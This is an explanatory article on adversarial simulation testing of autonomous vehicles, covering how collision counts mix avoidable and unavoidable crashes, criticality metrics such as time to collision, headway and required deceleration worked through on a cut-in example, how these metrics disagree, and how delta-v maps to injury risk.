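# Measuring how severe an adversarial driving manoeuvre is, and when an autonomous vehicle has failed

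## Adversarial manoeuvres and the four questions asked about them

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that software, rather than a person, steers, accelerates and brakes. Its developer has to show that it is safe enough for public roads. Long test drives are a poor way to do this because dangerous encounters are rare in ordinary traffic. Xiao, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* that reaching statistical confidence from road mileage alone would require driving extremely large distances. Developers therefore do much of their testing in simulation, where they can stage a dangerous encounter as often as they like. In adversarial testing, a program designs the movements of another road user to provoke a collision. This method produces many collisions, but it is harder to work out what they show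 about the vehicle.

The tested vehicle is the autonomous vehicle whose safety is in question. Many papers, including *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026), call it the ego vehicle; others use "target" or "system under test". The adversary is the other road user, real or simulated, whose manoeuvre puts the tested vehicle under pressure. The adversary need not mean harm. It may be a careless driver, or a pedestrian crossing the road, as in the tests in *An NCAP-like Safety Indicator for Self-Driving Cars* (Cai Huang and Kurniawati, 2021). It may also be a hostile driver. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) looked for manoeuvres that such a driver could use to disrupt an autonomous vehicle's mission while keeping their own liability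 low.

A trajectory is the record of a road user's positions and speeds over time. In Xiao and colleagues' simulations, it consists of two coordinates, a speed and a heading at every time step, and the road user's acceleration and rate of turn determine the next step. A scenario is a stretch of traffic, including the road layout, the road users and their trajectories. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a systematic review of 86 papers from 2017 to 2020, distinguishes logical scenarios from concrete ones. The parameters of a logical scenario have ranges, such as a gap of 5 to 50 metres when a car cuts in, while every parameter of a concrete scenario has a single value. Most of the reviewed methods start from a logical scenario and search for dangerous concrete ones.

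### How the search works

The engineer fixes a starting scene consisting of a road, the tested vehicle, the adversary and any other traffic. The simulator then runs the tested vehicle's driving software step by step while the adversary follows a trajectory proposed by a search program. The search program scores each run, usually giving collisions the highest score. If there is no collision, the score rises the closer the two road users come to one, which is often measured by time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed. The program alters the trajectory, runs the simulation again and builds on the alterations that raised the score. After hundreds or thousands of runs, it has collected collisions and near misses that nobody had to write by hand.

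A guided search needs a graded score that can improve before the first collision happens. Random sampling can use a yes-or-no result for each run, as Zhang and colleagues explain, but it is inefficient when dangerous scenarios are rare. The engineer using a guided search therefore has to choose a measure of danger before testing starts, and that choice affects which collisions the search finds.

Methods differ in how much the program can vary. Many earlier methods adjusted a few constants, such as the adversary's starting position and speed. A full trajectory has a value at every instant, so there are far more possibilities to search. Most of the studies in Zhang and colleagues' review that search over trajectories treat the task as a sequence of decisions. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error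 which actions earn a reward. Its adversary shares a simulated two-lane highway with the tested vehicle and at each step changes lane to the left or right, speeds up, slows down or continues as before. A second stage takes the action sequences that led to failures and replays them from different starting positions, lanes and speeds.

*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026) uses two language models to generate scenarios. The weaker model writes them in batches of ten, as sequences of target positions and speeds on a nine-cell grid around the tested vehicle. The stronger model gives new instructions only when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. In the paper's example of such a stall, the search refines a cut-in, a manoeuvre in which a car moves into the lane just ahead of another, until the tested vehicle has to brake to avoid a collision. The search then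 keeps producing similar near misses.

According to *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026), most existing methods take the starting scene from driving data and vary only what the adversary does next, which limits the opportunities for a dangerous encounter. Some methods use no adversary and instead extract risky episodes from recorded traffic, or construct them from traffic rules and accident statistics. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) describes both of these alternatives but calls the adversarial approach dominant.

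### What a count of collisions mixes together

The obvious way to use the results is to count collisions and to treat the vehicle with fewer of them as the safer one. The test behind such a count is that the tested vehicle and the adversary never touch. This is a safety property: a statement, true or false of a whole trajectory, that something bad never happens. If d(t) is the distance between the outlines of the two road users at time t, the property holds of their joint trajectory when

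d(t) > 0 for every t from 0 to T,

where T is the end of the run. A single instant with d(t) = 0 breaks it, and nothing that happens later can repair it.

This property depends only on distance. It is false whether the tested vehicle failed to brake for a slow car in plain view, the adversary jumped sideways faster than any car can move, or the adversary swerved in so late that no driver could have stopped. A collision count counts all three cases alike.

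Xiao and colleagues measured how large the mixture can be. They took collisions that four generators produced in urban scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and checked each against a reference driver facing the same adversary trajectory. The reference driver is a computed model of a competent and careful human. They also recorded how often the adversary's motion exceeded set limits on acceleration, sideways acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

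| Generator | Collisions the reference driver would have avoided | Time steps in which the adversary exceeded a limit |
|---|---|---|
| STRIVE | 7.3% | 36.39% |
| SafeSim | 44.8% | 12.94% |
| Bezier-CAT | 21.1% | 73.08% |
| CARS | 88.7% | 0.04% |

At these rates, a thousand collisions from STRIVE would include about 73 that count against the tested vehicle, and a thousand from CARS about 887. Xiao and colleagues designed CARS to produce avoidable collisions, so its lead is unsurprising. The figures for the other three generators matter more here, though both columns probably make them look somewhat worse than they are. The reference driver can only brake, so a collision that steering could have avoided counts as unavoidable. An ordinary car on a dry road can also exceed the 3 m/s² limit on sideways acceleration. Even with generous allowance for both restrictions, most of STRIVE's collisions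 would be poor evidence of a fault.

Ghazal and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In the CARLA driving simulator, 90.79% of their scenarios ended in a collision, but only 60.04% of the collisions with CARLA's built-in autopilot counted as avoidable. They judged this with a rough check for free space beside or ahead of the tested vehicle in the last two seconds. They call the check weak evidence, and they chose its parameters themselves. The 60.04% is an average over two speed policies for the tested vehicle, with 39.80% of collisions avoidable under one and 80.27% under the other.

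Some collision rates measure only how effective the adversary is. In one phase of the evaluation in *SaFeR* (2026), the tested vehicle replays a recorded path without reacting, and a higher collision rate counts as a success for the adversary. This is a reasonable way to compare adversaries, but the rate does not show how safely the tested vehicle drives, because the vehicle cannot react.

Zhang and colleagues found that most studies that searched over trajectories did not consider whether the failure was avoidable. One of these studies counted any collision, and a closer look at the results found the pedestrian responsible for some of them. More recent work tries to count collisions more selectively. *Generating Critical Scenarios for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2024) leaves out collisions with obstacles that appear suddenly within the vehicle's safety zone, and those in which another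 road user runs into the tested vehicle from the side or rear. This can also exclude collisions that the tested vehicle caused, such as when it pulls out in front of fast traffic and is hit from the side or rear.

Humeniuk and colleagues look at what the adversary did before the impact. They discard a collision as invalid if the adversary cut in or braked at less than a safe distance, or accelerated into the tested vehicle from behind. Each of these conditions is also a breach of a safety property, but by the adversary. They then reward the adversary only for valid collisions, whereas earlier methods often rewarded all collisions alike. In their experiments, a learning adversary rewarded for any collision found fewer valid ones than a simpler search that fixed all of the adversary's actions in advance. They think this is probably because rewarding every collision does not direct the search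 towards valid ones. If so, counting invalid collisions makes the search look for the wrong collisions, as well as distorting the reported results.

### Four questions

To judge a manoeuvre and its outcome, one has to ask four things separately.

One question is how close the road users came to colliding. This closeness is usually called criticality, and it depends on where they were and how they moved, regardless of how much damage a collision would have caused. A count of collisions discards nearly all of this information, since a miss by five centimetres and a miss by fifty metres are both recorded as no collision.

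One of the four questions is how harmful a collision would have been, meaning how much injury or damage it would have caused. A count of collisions does not capture this, because a scrape at walking pace and a head-on crash between two fast cars each add one. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so how close a manoeuvre came to a collision is not enough to measure its risk.

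How plausible was the manoeuvre? The answer depends on whether a road user could physically have moved that way and whether real road users do. Search programs have often left out how real road users behave. Of the 45 studies in Zhang and colleagues' review that varied only constant parameters, 9 took account of how often the values occur in real traffic, and the others treated all values as equally likely. Simulators do little to correct this, because popular ones move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or replay recordings of it, and Rahmani and colleagues argue that neither method reproduces how real drivers interact.

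Unlike the other questions, whether the tested vehicle should have coped with the manoeuvre requires a standard of driving as well as a measurement. Zhang and colleagues hold that an autonomous vehicle should tolerate a certain amount of misbehaviour by others, and that it has a shortcoming if it doesn't. Misbehaviour beyond that amount takes the vehicle outside its operational design domain, the set of conditions for which its developer designed it. They concede that this limit is vague, because they know of no method that defines such a domain completely.

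The title of *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023) similarly separates plausibility from coping. The paper also shows that "preventable" can be read in two ways. It can require the vehicle to do better than a skilled and attentive human over a whole category of scenarios, or to avoid each individual collision that such a human would avoid. A vehicle can meet the first standard and still crash in particular cases that the human would have handled.

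The answers to the four questions vary independently. A last-moment drift across the centre line is plausible and extremely harmful, and an oncoming vehicle may be unable to respond effectively. A tested vehicle that scrapes a parked car does little harm but should have avoided it.

The literature uses "severity" for several of these things, often without specifying which. In ISO 26262, severity refers to harm. Xiao and colleagues grade the severity of their scenarios as easy, medium or hard by how strongly the reference driver has to brake, which is closer to criticality and has no connection to injury. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports in its conclusion that its method reveals "more severe collision cases", which could have either meaning. Cai Huang and Kurniawati use another quantity that could be called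 severity, which is how similar the adversary's safe trajectories are to nearby ones that end in a collision.

"Criticality" is not much clearer. Most of the papers in Zhang and colleagues' review give a measure of it but no explicit definition. Ghazal and colleagues compute a criticality score as a weighted sum of four terms. Three measure closeness, using the lowest time to collision, the smallest distance and the shortfall from a safety distance. The fourth measures how early in the run the collision happened, which has more to do with the efficiency of testing than with danger. Two scenarios can therefore have the same score for different reasons. "Adversarial severity" works as an umbrella term for how demanding or dangerous a manoeuvre is, but a claim that one manoeuvre is more severe than another has no definite meaning until someone names the measure.

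### The cut-in, cases A and B

An example can show how the measures differ. The tested vehicle is driving on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when another car, the adversary, enters its lane ahead of it at a steady 20 m/s (72 km/h). The gap, measured from the front of the tested vehicle to the rear of the adversary at the moment of entry, is 20 metres in case A and 8 metres in case B. The cases are otherwise identical and are two concrete scenarios from the same logical scenario.

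B is more dangerous than A because the speeds are the same but the gap is less than half as long. A search that rewards closeness would rank B above A and then try even shorter gaps. If the tested vehicle hits the other car in both cases, each crash adds one to the count. But the crash in A may well have happened because the software braked late or not at all. In B, there may have been too little room for any braking to help, in which case the crash is weak evidence against the software. Humeniuk and colleagues give a cut-in at an unsafe distance, with too little time to react, as their example of an invalid interaction.

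The more dangerous manoeuvre may provide weaker evidence that the tested vehicle failed. If so, a search that only increases the danger will tend to move away from the collisions most worth finding. Whether this holds for a gap of 8 metres at these speeds depends on how hard the tested vehicle can brake, how soon it can start braking, and how early it could have seen the other car coming across.

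## Measures of how close a manoeuvre comes to a collision

A gap of 8 metres is ample in a slow queue and very little at 30 m/s. Engineers therefore measure closeness by combining the gap with the speeds of the two road users and, in most cases, a motion model, which is an assumption about what each of them will do next. Two measures can rate the same instant differently because the car in front keeps its speed in one motion model and brakes in the other. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) compares 43 of these measures, known as criticality metrics. The oldest come from studies of human drivers in the 1960s and 1970s.

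### Time to collision and headway

Let d be the gap between the front of the tested vehicle and the rear of the adversary, v₁ the speed of the tested vehicle and v₂ the speed of the adversary. As long as the tested vehicle is faster, the gap shrinks by v₁ − v₂ every second, and the time to collision is

TTC = d / (v₁ − v₂).

In the motion model used here, both vehicles keep their present speed and direction. In the cut-in, the closing speed is 30 − 20 = 10 m/s, so TTC is 2.0 s in case A and 0.8 s in case B. Westhofen and colleagues define TTC more generally as the earliest time at which a motion model predicts contact, or infinity if it predicts none. This definition allows other motion models. In "modified" TTC, for instance, both vehicles keep their present acceleration.

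Time headway is the time the tested vehicle needs to reach the place where the adversary is now:

THW = d / v₁.

Headway assumes only that the tested vehicle keeps its speed, and the adversary's speed is not in the formula. It is 0.67 s in case A and 0.27 s in case B. Authorities in several countries use headway to advise drivers on following distance and to set thresholds for fines. Papers differ on which point of the leading car they measure to. *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (Singh, Weng and colleagues, 2023) calls the quantity above "gap time" and measures headway to the front of the leading car. For an adversary 4.5 m long, this raises headway to 0.82 s in case A and 0.42 s in case B.

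TTC and headway can each miss a danger that the other detects. Suppose two cars drive 5 m apart, both at 30 m/s. The closing speed is zero, so TTC is infinite, as it would be on an empty road. If the leading car brakes at 6 m/s² and the follower brakes equally hard 0.75 s later, they collide about 1.5 s after the first car began to brake. TTC gives no warning because it assumes that neither car brakes, but the headway of only 0.17 s does. Headway, in turn, does not account for the leading car's speed. If the follower drives at 30 m/s, an adversary 20 m ahead gives a headway of 0.67 s whether it drives at 29 m/s or 5 m/s, while TTC drops from 20 s to 0.8 s.

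### Required deceleration

Neither time shows how hard the tested vehicle has to brake. If it brakes steadily at a, its closing speed reaches zero after (v₁ − v₂)/a seconds, and in that time the gap shrinks by (v₁ − v₂)²/(2a). Braking just prevents the collision when this distance equals the gap, which gives the required deceleration:

a_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2d).

The motion model is that the adversary keeps its speed while the tested vehicle brakes immediately at a constant rate. The required deceleration is 100/40 = 2.5 m/s² in case A and 100/16 = 6.25 m/s² in case B.

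Since the time to collision (TTC) is d/(v₁ − v₂), the formula can also be written as a_req = (v₁ − v₂)/(2 × TTC). Two manoeuvres with the same TTC can therefore require different braking. At a TTC of 2 s, the required deceleration is 2.5 m/s² for a closing speed of 10 m/s and 7.5 m/s² for 30 m/s.

No vehicle brakes the instant another car appears. Software needs time to detect the car and decide, and brakes need time to build up pressure. Several of the measures that Singh and colleagues describe include a reaction time during which the following car holds its speed. With a delay of t_r seconds on this assumption, the gap has already shrunk by (v₁ − v₂) × t_r when braking starts, so

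a_req = (v₁ − v₂)² / (2(d − (v₁ − v₂) × t_r)).

A delay of 0.75 s uses up 7.5 m. In case A, 12.5 m remain and the required deceleration rises from 2.5 to 4.0 m/s². In case B, 0.5 m remains and the required deceleration rises from 6.25 to 100 m/s², about ten times the acceleration due to gravity. A delay of 0.70 s would halve this last figure, so its exact value matters little, but no car could brake that hard. If the delay equals or exceeds the TTC, the cars touch before braking begins and the formula no longer applies.

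| Measure | Assumed of the tested vehicle | Assumed of the adversary | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | keeps its speed | keeps its speed | 2.0 s | 0.8 s |
| Time headway | keeps its speed | nothing | 0.67 s | 0.27 s |
| Required deceleration | brakes steadily at once | keeps its speed | 2.5 m/s² | 6.25 m/s² |
| Required deceleration after a delay | keeps its speed for 0.75 s, then brakes steadily | keeps its speed | 4.0 m/s² | 100 m/s² |

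B is the closer call by all four measures. It is two and a half times as close as A by TTC and headway, but the deceleration required after the delay is twenty-five times as high in B and is impossible to achieve.

The brake threat number is the deceleration required to avoid a collision divided by the greatest deceleration available. A value of 1 or more means that braking alone will not prevent the collision under the motion model. Singh and colleagues computed it with limits of 6 and 9.82 m/s², both taken from earlier papers. Case B without a delay scores 1.04 with the lower limit, which makes the collision unavoidable by braking alone, but 0.64 with the higher limit, which puts the required deceleration well within the available braking.

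Assumptions about the adversary matter at least as much. The potential index for collision with urgent deceleration (PICUD) is the distance that would remain between two cars if the leader braked to a halt and the follower did the same after a reaction time. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the tested vehicle in case A needs 105 m to stop. It has only 53 m, made up of the 20 m gap and the adversary's own stopping distance of about 33 m. Case A, which looked manageable at 4.0 m/s², is now 52 m short. The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of careful driving, is based on a similar worst case.

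Some formulas also fail without an obvious error. Deceleration to safety time is the braking needed to reach a chosen time gap t_s behind the adversary, and its formula replaces d in the required deceleration with d − v₂ × t_s. Singh and colleagues set t_s to 1.4 s. At 20 m/s this requires a gap of 28 m, which is more than either cut-in leaves, so the formula returns −6.25 m/s² for case A and −2.5 m/s² for case B. A program that sorted scenarios by this number without checking its sign would rank both among the least dangerous.

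### Crossing paths

TTC often fails at junctions. Even when two cars' paths cross, a motion model that treats each car as a single point predicts a collision only if both reach the crossing at exactly the same time, which almost never happens.

Two cars, each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, approach each other's paths at right angles, both travelling at 10 m/s. The centre of the tested vehicle is 30 m from the point where the paths cross, and the centre of the other car is 25 m from it. If the cars are treated as points, they pass the crossing half a second apart and TTC is infinite, but the real cars collide after about 2.7 s. Predicting with the cars' outlines instead of points detects this collision, and Westhofen and colleagues recommend a similar approach. It doesn't help with near misses. If the other car starts 20 m from the crossing, the outlines never touch and TTC is infinite throughout,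 although the tested vehicle enters the shared patch of road only 0.37 s after the other car has left it.

This interval is the post-encroachment time. For a conflict area, meaning a patch of road that both road users pass over,

PET = (time at which the later one enters) − (time at which the earlier one leaves).

PET needs no motion model because the analyst reads both times off the recorded trajectories, but this also means it can only be calculated afterwards. Predictive encroachment time is instead the difference between the times at which a motion model predicts the two road users will reach the crossing. If they are modelled as points moving at constant speed, it is 1.0 s for the near miss and 0.5 s for the collision. It therefore ranks the two correctly, whereas TTC is infinite for both.

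PET records the outcome of an encounter but not the effort needed to avoid a collision. If the tested vehicle makes an emergency stop short of the junction and waits, it enters the conflict area late and PET is large, as if the encounter had been relaxed. PET also suits the cut-in badly. The conflict area can be defined as the line across the lane at the position of the adversary's rear bumper when it enters. A tested vehicle that does not brake reaches that line 0.67 s later, so PET equals the headway and does not reflect the crash that follows further down the road at 2.0 s. Singh and colleagues left PET out of their comparison of following cars because such traffic does not always have a conflict point.

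Westhofen and colleagues conclude that a measure is valid only for certain types of scenario, and that engineers should choose it to fit the task. In a detailed example, they select measures for ranking simulated versions of an unprotected left turn, in which a car turns across oncoming traffic without a signal phase of its own. From their 43 measures, they remove three because they concern pedestrians and cyclists, and headway and deceleration to safety time because they apply to car-following. They also remove TTC and its relatives, because a simple motion model may not predict a collision for long enough, and yes-or-no measures, because a search program needs a graded score to improve. The remaining measures include PET, its predictive version, required acceleration, the brake threat number, jerk and several estimates of collision probability.

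The procedure is sensible, but its ratings rest on the experts' own judgement, and Westhofen and colleagues report finding no published evidence on validity or reliability for many of the measures. The rating for required deceleration looks inconsistent. They define this measure as zero whenever the motion model predicts no collision, so at a junction it should have the same defect that disqualified TTC. The review also describes a variant for urban junctions that counts the required acceleration only when the predicted arrival times are also close together. This variant addresses false alarms but does not help with near misses in which the model predicts no contact.

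### Thresholds and one number per scenario

A measure gives a number for each instant, but a test report usually needs a verdict for each run. A threshold turns the number into a yes or no, and the TTC formula does not determine what that threshold should be. With a threshold of 3 s, both cut-ins are critical; with 1.5 s, only case B is; with 0.5 s, neither is.

Published thresholds depend on their purpose. Westhofen and colleagues collect several for time to brake, which is the time left before the last moment at which braking can still prevent a collision. In case A, with braking at 6 m/s², it is 1.17 s. One study used a threshold of 1 s because human drivers need about that long to react, and found that people felt a situation was critical at 0.6 s. Another used 0.4 s to decide whether an automated system could still choose braking as its emergency manoeuvre. A lower threshold is enough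 for a computer that reacts faster than a person, so a value taken from research on human drivers may flag situations that are routine for the software.

The series of values also has to be reduced to one, which for TTC is usually the minimum over the run. Suppose that in case A the tested vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.75 s. TTC is 2.0 s when the adversary enters and 1.25 s when braking starts. It reaches its minimum of 1.18 s half a second later, then rises to infinity as the vehicles' speeds match, with 4.2 m left between them.

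If the vehicle instead brakes at exactly the required 4.0 m/s², the gap and the closing speed reach zero together, and TTC also falls to zero. A crash has the same minimum TTC, but here the bumpers at worst touch with no closing speed. The highest required deceleration is 4.0 m/s² in both versions, so the two runs are equally demanding by that measure, even though this one counts as a collision by minimum TTC.

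Other summaries take duration into account. Time exposed TTC is the total time that TTC spends below a threshold. In the run with harder braking, it is 2.2 s for a threshold of 3 s and 1.3 s for a threshold of 1.5 s. Time integrated TTC adds up the shortfall below the threshold over time, which gives 3.3 s² in the same run for the 3 s threshold. The mean is useless for TTC, since a single instant of equal speed makes it infinite. If several other road users are present, the analyst must also decide whether to take the worst of them or some combination. Westhofen and colleagues do not think the best way to summarise over time is known yet, and they call for experiments that compare the options.

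Any threshold will miss some critical situations and flag some harmless ones. Sensitivity is the share of critical situations that the measure flags, and specificity is the share of harmless ones that it doesn't flag. Raising a TTC threshold catches more critical situations but also causes more false alarms. False alarms are acceptable when someone is filtering thousands of hours of recordings for later inspection, but both kinds of error are harder to accept when a vehicle's pass mark depends on the measure.

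In *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues (2026) show how extreme the trade-off between missed critical objects and false alarms can become. They were studying a slightly different problem, which objects a vehicle must perceive to stay safe. They labelled 5.46 million objects in simulated accident scenarios as critical or not and applied established measures to them. Of the objects that TTC flagged, 99% were critical, but it found only 8% of the critical ones. Time to accident, the TTC at the moment when someone starts an evasive manoeuvre, flagged almost everything, so it found 97% of the critical objects, but 92% of its alarms were false. Both results depend on the labels, which the researchers based partly on TTC and RSS, and this may partly explain why so few of TTC's alarms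 were false.

### How far the measures agree

Singh and colleagues tested whether the measures also disagree away from junctions, which would make the choice of measure matter on motorways. They used the simplest kind of traffic, one car behind another on a straight road, partly because every measure in their study works there. The study covered 33 measures published between 1967 and 2022, which made 51 variants with different settings for reaction time, braking limits and so on. Of the 33 measures, 22 use a motion model, nine transform what was observed, as headway does, and two estimate future safety statistically from the amount and kind of driving recorded.

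The variants ran on two datasets. HighD contains ordinary traffic on German motorways, with no collisions and a gap of more than 20 m in 90.5% of its moments. The other, VICE, comes from tests of seven cars on a closed course in the United States between 2017 and 2019. Six of the cars were models on sale with driver assistance. VICE supplied 1,366 incidents, of which 117 ended in a collision and 22% had a smallest gap under 2 m. These crashes and near misses were staged following draft test procedures and may not resemble those on public roads.

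Singh and colleagues converted all the measures' outputs into classifications, because seconds, metres and yes-or-no results can't be compared directly. For measures that give a number, they took pairs of moments and noted whether the measure ranked the first as riskier than the second, less risky or equal. The agreement index of two measures is the share of pairs that both classify the same way. For example, TTC and headway agree on the pair made up of cases A and B. They disagree when case A is paired with the two cars driving 5 m apart at equal speed, because TTC ranks case A as riskier and headway ranks it as less risky. For measures that give a yes-or-no result, the index is the share of moments on which the results match. The index ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement.

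The mean over all the comparisons was 0.650, with a standard deviation of 0.262.

| Data | What the measures produce | Mean agreement | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | a number for each moment | 0.516 | 0.268 |
| Crash and near-miss tests | a number for each moment | 0.663 | 0.198 |
| Crash and near-miss tests | a number for each incident | 0.666 | 0.262 |
| Motorway traffic | a verdict for each moment | 0.734 | 0.278 |
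| Crash and near-miss tests | a verdict for each moment | 0.924 | 0.044 |

In ordinary traffic, where agreement was lowest, the average pair of measures did hardly better than chance, since two unrelated rankings with no ties would agree on about half of all pairs of moments. Ties explain some of this. TTC is infinite whenever the gap is not closing, so it ranks all such moments as equal, while headway nearly always ranks one above another. Most moments in HighD are also harmless, so the order of their risk matters little.

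The highest figure may also overstate how well the measures agree. Singh and colleagues attribute it to the many dangerous events in the test data, but even in those data most moments are unremarkable. TTC was below 3 s in 4% to 20% of them, depending on the car. Two unrelated measures that each flagged 10% of all moments would still agree on 82% of them, because both would classify most moments as safe.

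Small differences in assumptions can greatly change a measure's results. TTC and modified TTC differ only in whether they assume the cars' present acceleration continues, yet they agreed on just 67% of pairs in the motorway data. Some of the disagreement between measures comes from using them outside their range. A United Nations rule for automated lane keeping below 60 km/h, applied to motorway traffic, flagged every car above that speed that had another in front of it. One version of RSS with a reaction time of 1.9 s also flagged far too much. Westhofen and colleagues' warning about matching a measure to its scenario evidently applies within car-following as well.

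Which car is worst also depends on the measure. Among five of the cars in the crash tests, Car 7 had the most collisions for the distance it drove, but Car 5 spent the largest share of its time with a TTC below 3 s, 20.3% against 16.5% for Car 7. Car 6 was worst on one of the two statistical measures. A manufacturer could choose the measure that favoured its car, and a regulator using a different one could get a different ranking from the same recordings.

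Singh and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot justify a new measure merely by showing that its results look right on some data, because there is no consensus to compare the results with. They do not recommend a measure themselves. Their conclusion seems correct. Because the measures disagree, a result such as "the new software halves the number of critical situations" is established only for the measure, motion model and threshold that produced it, and may not hold for others. The disagreement does not prove that any of the measures is wrong. Headway and TTC, for example, differ over the tailgating car because they measure different things.

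### Measures meant for every scenario

Gamerdinger and colleagues think choosing a separate measure for each scenario makes testing complicated and its results hard to explain. They replaced the formulas with statistical models trained to classify each object as critical or not. The models use the object's type, size, position, direction and relative velocity, and how well the vehicle's sensors can detect it. The best model, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), found 94% of the critical objects, and 93% of the objects it flagged were critical. Among the established measures, RSS had the best combined score. It found 24% of the critical objects, and 70% of the objects it flagged were critical.

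A formula proposed for pedestrians calculates the area a pedestrian could reach at a fast walk of 2.8 m/s, allowing for sudden turns, and flags the pedestrian if this area overlaps the one the vehicle could reach. It found 45% of the critical pedestrians, compared with 3% for time-to-collision (TTC).

The random forest's lead is probably real, but smaller than it looks. It was trained on the same labels later used to evaluate it, while the older measures were judged by a definition of "critical" they weren't designed for. Gamerdinger and colleagues also chose the model's decision threshold on the test data, which inflates its measured performance. All the scenarios come from a single simulated collection, so "scenario-independent" means that one model covers the various situations in that collection. Its performance on real traffic is unknown.

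New work on adversarial testing still relies on TTC. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* presents AdvScene, a generator that chooses where an adversary starts and where it is heading. The paper's two main scores are the share of runs in which the lowest TTC falls below 3 s (5.64% for AdvScene, against 1.26% for scenes taken from recorded traffic) and the share in which the tested vehicle, while moving, hits something with its front (0.97% against 0.15%). The paper's TTC counts only the tested vehicle's own movement towards others, which is sensible when the aim is to find that vehicle's faults.

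The generator was also rewarded during training for a low time to collision (TTC). If a run had no front-end collision, the reward grew as the lowest TTC fell from 3 s towards zero. Removing this reward in one set-up cut the share of runs whose lowest TTC was below 3 s from 10.04% to 7.06%, while the difference in front-end collisions stayed within the margin of error. So part of the gain in the TTC score comes from training the generator on TTC itself.

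A TTC below 3 s is also not necessarily a near miss. One of the driving programs in the study reached its destination in at least 90% of AdvScene's runs but had the highest share of low TTC values, up to 14.14%, and the paper concludes that it got there mostly through near misses. However, at a closing speed of 5 m/s, a TTC of 3 s requires braking at only 0.83 m/s², which is ordinary when approaching a slower car. At 30 m/s, it requires 5 m/s². The share of low TTC values does not distinguish these cases. The required deceleration would, and it can be calculated from the same gap and speeds.

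## Measures of the harm a collision would do

No measure of closeness accounts for how badly a collision would hurt the people in it. Suppose one car creeps forward in a queue at 1 m/s, half a metre behind a stopped car, while another passes a pedestrian at the kerb at 14 m/s (50 km/h). The first car has a TTC of 0.5 s and will almost certainly tap the bumper ahead. The second has an infinite TTC because the pedestrian is not in its path. A collision with the pedestrian is unlikely but could be fatal. Ranking the two cases by the harm a collision would do therefore reverses their order by criticality.

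*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares how standards define harm. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people, so a scrape that damages only paint does not count as harm. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also counts damage to property and the environment. Most numerical measures follow ISO 26262 and estimate injuries.

### Impact speed and delta-v

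Impact speed is the closing speed at the moment of contact. If the tested vehicle in case B brakes at 7.6 m/s² over the half metre left after a delay of 0.75 s, then

impact speed = √(10² − 2 × 7.6 × 0.5) ≈ 9.6 m/s.

Without any braking, the impact speed in case B would be 10 m/s. The same braking response prevents the collision in case A, but if the software never brakes, the cars also collide at 10 m/s. An unbraked crash in A would therefore be slightly worse than the braked crash in B, although B leaves far less room to avoid a collision.

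Delta-v is the change of speed that a vehicle undergoes in the crash. It depends on the masses as well as the impact speed. If the two cars do not rebound, they leave the collision at a common speed, and conservation of momentum gives

Δv₁ = v_impact × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) and Δv₂ = v_impact × m₁ / (m₁ + m₂),

where m₁ is the mass of the tested vehicle and m₂ that of the adversary. With equal masses, each car's delta-v is half the impact speed, or 4.8 m/s in case B. The tested vehicle drops from 29.6 to 24.8 m/s and the adversary jumps from 20 to 24.8 m/s. Any rebound would increase both changes.

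If the tested vehicle weighs 2,000 kg and the adversary 1,000 kg, their velocities change by 3.2 and 6.4 m/s respectively, so the people in the lighter car are hurt more. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (Wieberneit, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2025) quotes crash statistics that show the same pattern. Per 10,000 crashes, 4.1 occupants died in the heaviest 1% of vehicles and 15.8 in the lightest 1%. In the cars they collided with, the figures were 37 deaths for the heaviest and 2.6 for the lightest. A measure that uses only the tested vehicle's delta-v would give a heavy vehicle a good score partly because other people suffer the harm.

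### From delta-v to injury

An injury-risk curve gives the probability of an injury at or above a stated severity for each value of delta-v. The usual severity scale is the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which runs from 1 (minor) through 3 (serious) to 6 (untreatable). A person's MAIS (maximum AIS) is the level of their worst single injury, so MAIS 3+ means they have at least one injury of level 3 or above.

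Wang (2022), in *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V*, fitted such curves for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, using crashes from 2010 to 2015. The curve for MAIS 3+ in frontal crashes is

p(D) = 1 / (1 + e^(6.9774 − 0.1620 D)),

with D, the delta-v, in miles per hour. Case B's 4.8 m/s is about 10.7 mph, which gives a probability of 0.5%. The driver of the struck car needs the rear-end curve instead. The table applies Wang's formulas to both drivers and, for comparison, to a frontal crash with a delta-v of 30 mph.

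| Injury | Striking car in case B | Struck car in case B | Frontal crash, delta-v 13.4 m/s (30 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAIS 1+ | 36% | 25% | 74% |
| MAIS 2+ | 3.2% | 1.0% | 34% |
| MAIS 3+ | 0.5% | 0.2% | 11% |
| Death | 0.06% | 0.006% | 1.3% |

Delta-v rises less than threefold from case B to the last column, while the risk of death rises about twentyfold.

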